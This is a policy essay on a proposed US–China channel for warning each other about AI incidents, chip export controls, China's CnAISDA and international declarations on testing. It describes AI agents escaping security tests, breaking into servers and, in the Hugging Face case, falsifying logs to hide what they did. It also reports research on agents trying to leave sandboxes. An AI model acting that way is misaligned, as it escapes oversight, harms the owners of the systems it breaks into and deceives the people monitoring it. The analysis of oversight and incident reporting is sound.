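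Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's security test and breaks into a shipping firm's server in Hangzhou. The firm's booking system fails at nine in the morning.

1. If the damage is serious enough to count under China's incident rules, the firm has four hours to tell the authorities. Beijing could know by one in the afternoon, and would probably see that the attack came from computers in the United States.
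2. The American company may not have noticed. If it has, no federal law makes it tell Washington. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for a report to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and it's arguable whether this attack would qualify at all.
3. Beijing uses the channel to ask whether the attack was deliberate. The American official who answers has heard nothing about it and can't say.

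In the worst case, the Chinese government learns of an incident within four hours and the US government does not learn of it for 360 hours. Until then, the US government would have no information to pass on through the channel between them, and Chinese officials would have to decide whether the incident was an accident, a crime or an intelligence operation. A wrong guess could lead to retaliation.

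This is why Triolo says both governments first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents at home. A short first warning would be enough if it came within hours. It would have to say that the agent came from a test, whether the company had stopped it, and which network addresses the other side should block. The cause could follow later, since it might take a while to establish. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, falsified logs to hide what they had done.

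China's existing rules might not help much if the countries were reversed. They grade an incident by its damage, and it is unclear whether damage to a server in the US counts. If it doesn't, a Chinese developer might have no duty to report that its agent had broken into one.

Open weights make the problem harder. Bessent described warnings about incidents involving a country's own models. If someone in Brazil ran an agent on Kimi K3.1 Pro and it attacked an American hospital, the model would be Chinese, but Moonshot would have no record of what happened and couldn't switch the agent off, so China would have nothing to report. A duty to warn based on where the agent runs would make more sense, since the authorities there can at least order a data centre to shut it down. But Brazil isn't part of the channel, and neither is Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal.

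A warning may also reveal something its sender would rather keep secret. If the agent got in through a software flaw that nobody has fixed, a government that explains the attack also shows the other government how to exploit the flaw. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could agree to leave out technical details until the software's maker has issued a fix, but this would leave the victim exposed for longer.

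Even a well-designed channel fails if no one answers. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In the same article, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that the channel doesn't require the two countries to trust each other, only to accept that they share certain weaknesses. That seems right for setting up a channel, but a government told that an incident was an accident still has to decide whether to believe it. A record of prompt, accurate warnings about small incidents would help.

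### Chip controls and the talks

The negotiators in New York did not discuss American export controls on AI chips or chipmaking equipment, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Hungarian site Infostart in *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026). Neither China's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Trump's opening remarks there mentioned chips, as reported in Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The two leaders may still have raised the subject in private.

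Leaving chips out of the talks makes sense because both countries gain from warnings about an escaped agent, whatever chips China can buy. If the subjects were linked, China could ask for chips in return for warnings, and the US could withhold warnings to pressure China. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, argues more generally for starting with easier subjects because early results build trust (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

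The argument against leaving export controls out of the talks is that chip restrictions are a large part of what China objects to. Chen also says Beijing sees America's wish to widen its lead as the main problem in the AI competition. Chinese officials may therefore see a dialogue that excludes the controls as a way to restrain China's developers while the US keeps its advantage. The US announced its rule on renting chips abroad three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

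The subjects already affect each other. Trump reportedly put off some tougher chip limits before his trip to China, and told reporters that you don't want to "insult China just before you get there".

Leaving chips out seems sensible for the incident channel, which needs little more than telephone numbers, definitions and honest reports. It wouldn't work for an agreement to slow the training of the most powerful models, because each side would have to count the other's chips to know roughly how much computing power it was using. Trump has ruled out slowing down, so the negotiators don't yet face this problem. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

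### China's AI Safety and Development Association

China has taken part in the wider international discussion since the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. China and the US both signed the summit's declaration, which acknowledged that the most advanced models could do catastrophic harm. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) argues that the presence of senior Chinese figures at Bletchley helped make AI safety a respectable subject in Chinese policy, though economic growth still came first.

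After the summit, Britain and the US set up government institutes to test models. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), followed in February 2025. It is a network of existing research bodies, so the government did not have to choose one of them as the national institute. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

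CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Singer and colleagues found that, as of June 2025, it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. They find its claim of government support credible but could not establish its exact relationship with the government. They think the government backed it mostly to gain a place in international discussions, and less out of concern about catastrophe.

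A foreign institute that wants to compare test results therefore can't assume that CnAISDA has any. Other Chinese organisations, including CAICT and the Fudan group, do have results, and CnAISDA could still introduce the institute to them. CnAISDA has also helped to spread norms within China through the revised safety commitments for Chinese companies, which its members launched in July 2025.

### Rival declarations

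China has also promoted its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed at an annual conference in Shanghai in July 2025 with an emphasis on helping poorer countries benefit from AI. At the following year's conference, China made AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the developing world (Asia Times, 2026). These partnerships show demand for what China offers, but they don't necessarily involve membership in the organisation.

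The Ministry of Commerce has promised the organisation's members help with technology exports, without mentioning model testing. Countries that run Chinese models in their hospitals and ministries have an obvious interest in the models' test results, and members could reasonably ask for those results in return for joining.

China also wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Guo called the talks with Washington an "important pathway" towards global governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The two governments can agree to talk even though Trump, unlike China, treats global rules as a threat to America's lead.

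On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. So did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web, the signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. As with the Chinese commitments of 2024, the companies decide what is appropriate.

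The Paris Call's alerts might still reach further than the US–China channel in one respect, because OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to take part. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that companies were the missing element in the US–China plan. But the Paris Call's signers have no way to include an incident at a company that didn't sign.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The US and China both belong to the G20, so they would at least negotiate over the text, which they did not visibly do with the Paris Call.

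Human control of AI looks like the easiest of these subjects to agree on. Xi has called for it, Bessent says that Trump agrees at least for military decisions, and endorsing the principle doesn't require anyone to change what they do. Agreement on independent checks will be much harder, because Trump opposes international regulation and the G20 works by consensus. Britain may have to choose between a text that everyone signs and one that obliges developers to let outsiders test their models.

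### Who exchanges test results

So far most of these channels have produced statements. Working arrangements for testing exist mainly among the US and its allies:

| Channel | Who takes part | What they are known to have exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Both governments | Views on risks; Bessent expects testing practices to follow |
| US–China incident channel | Both governments | No publicly known alerts |
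| UK AISI and CAISI | Britain and the US | Joint tests with published results, including those on Kimi K3 |
| CnAISDA | Chinese research bodies, in talks with foreign ones | Views |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and partner countries | No known test results |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Promises of testing and alerts |
| Manchester Compact | Planned for the G20 | Nothing yet |

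The American and Chinese governments are not known to have tested a model together. Several governments' AI safety institutes have run joint testing exercises through an international network that began in November 2024, but China was not a founding member. Britain and the United States jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, without a Chinese partner. K3's hosting arrangements limited what the testers could do, and a partner in Beijing might have been able to arrange better access.

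Test results pass between China and the United States through publication, which has not required a summit. Moonshot could read the K3 assessment four days before its own deadline for releasing the weights. American researchers can read Concordia's report on DeepSeek, and Alibaba has published a comparison of how often Chinese and American agents try to leave a sandbox.

An official exchange could add methods that developers and institutes keep private. Some are risky to share, because a good set of hacking tasks can also train a model to hack, and questions that measure knowledge of biological weapons may show an attacker what to learn. Others are fairly harmless to share, such as how many attempts to give a model, whether to switch off its filters, and how to tell when it has detected that it is being tested. The two governments could also run the same public benchmark, such as ExploitBench,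 on their own countries' models and compare scores.

The US could check the results more easily, because it could download a Chinese open-weight model and repeat the test with the model's refusal training intact or removed. Chinese testers can't do this with closed models such as GPT or Claude. They would have to trust American scores or ask for a supervised test on American servers with the safeguards off. The US government would probably refuse such a test, since it would show Chinese officials in detail the abilities it most wants to keep from them.
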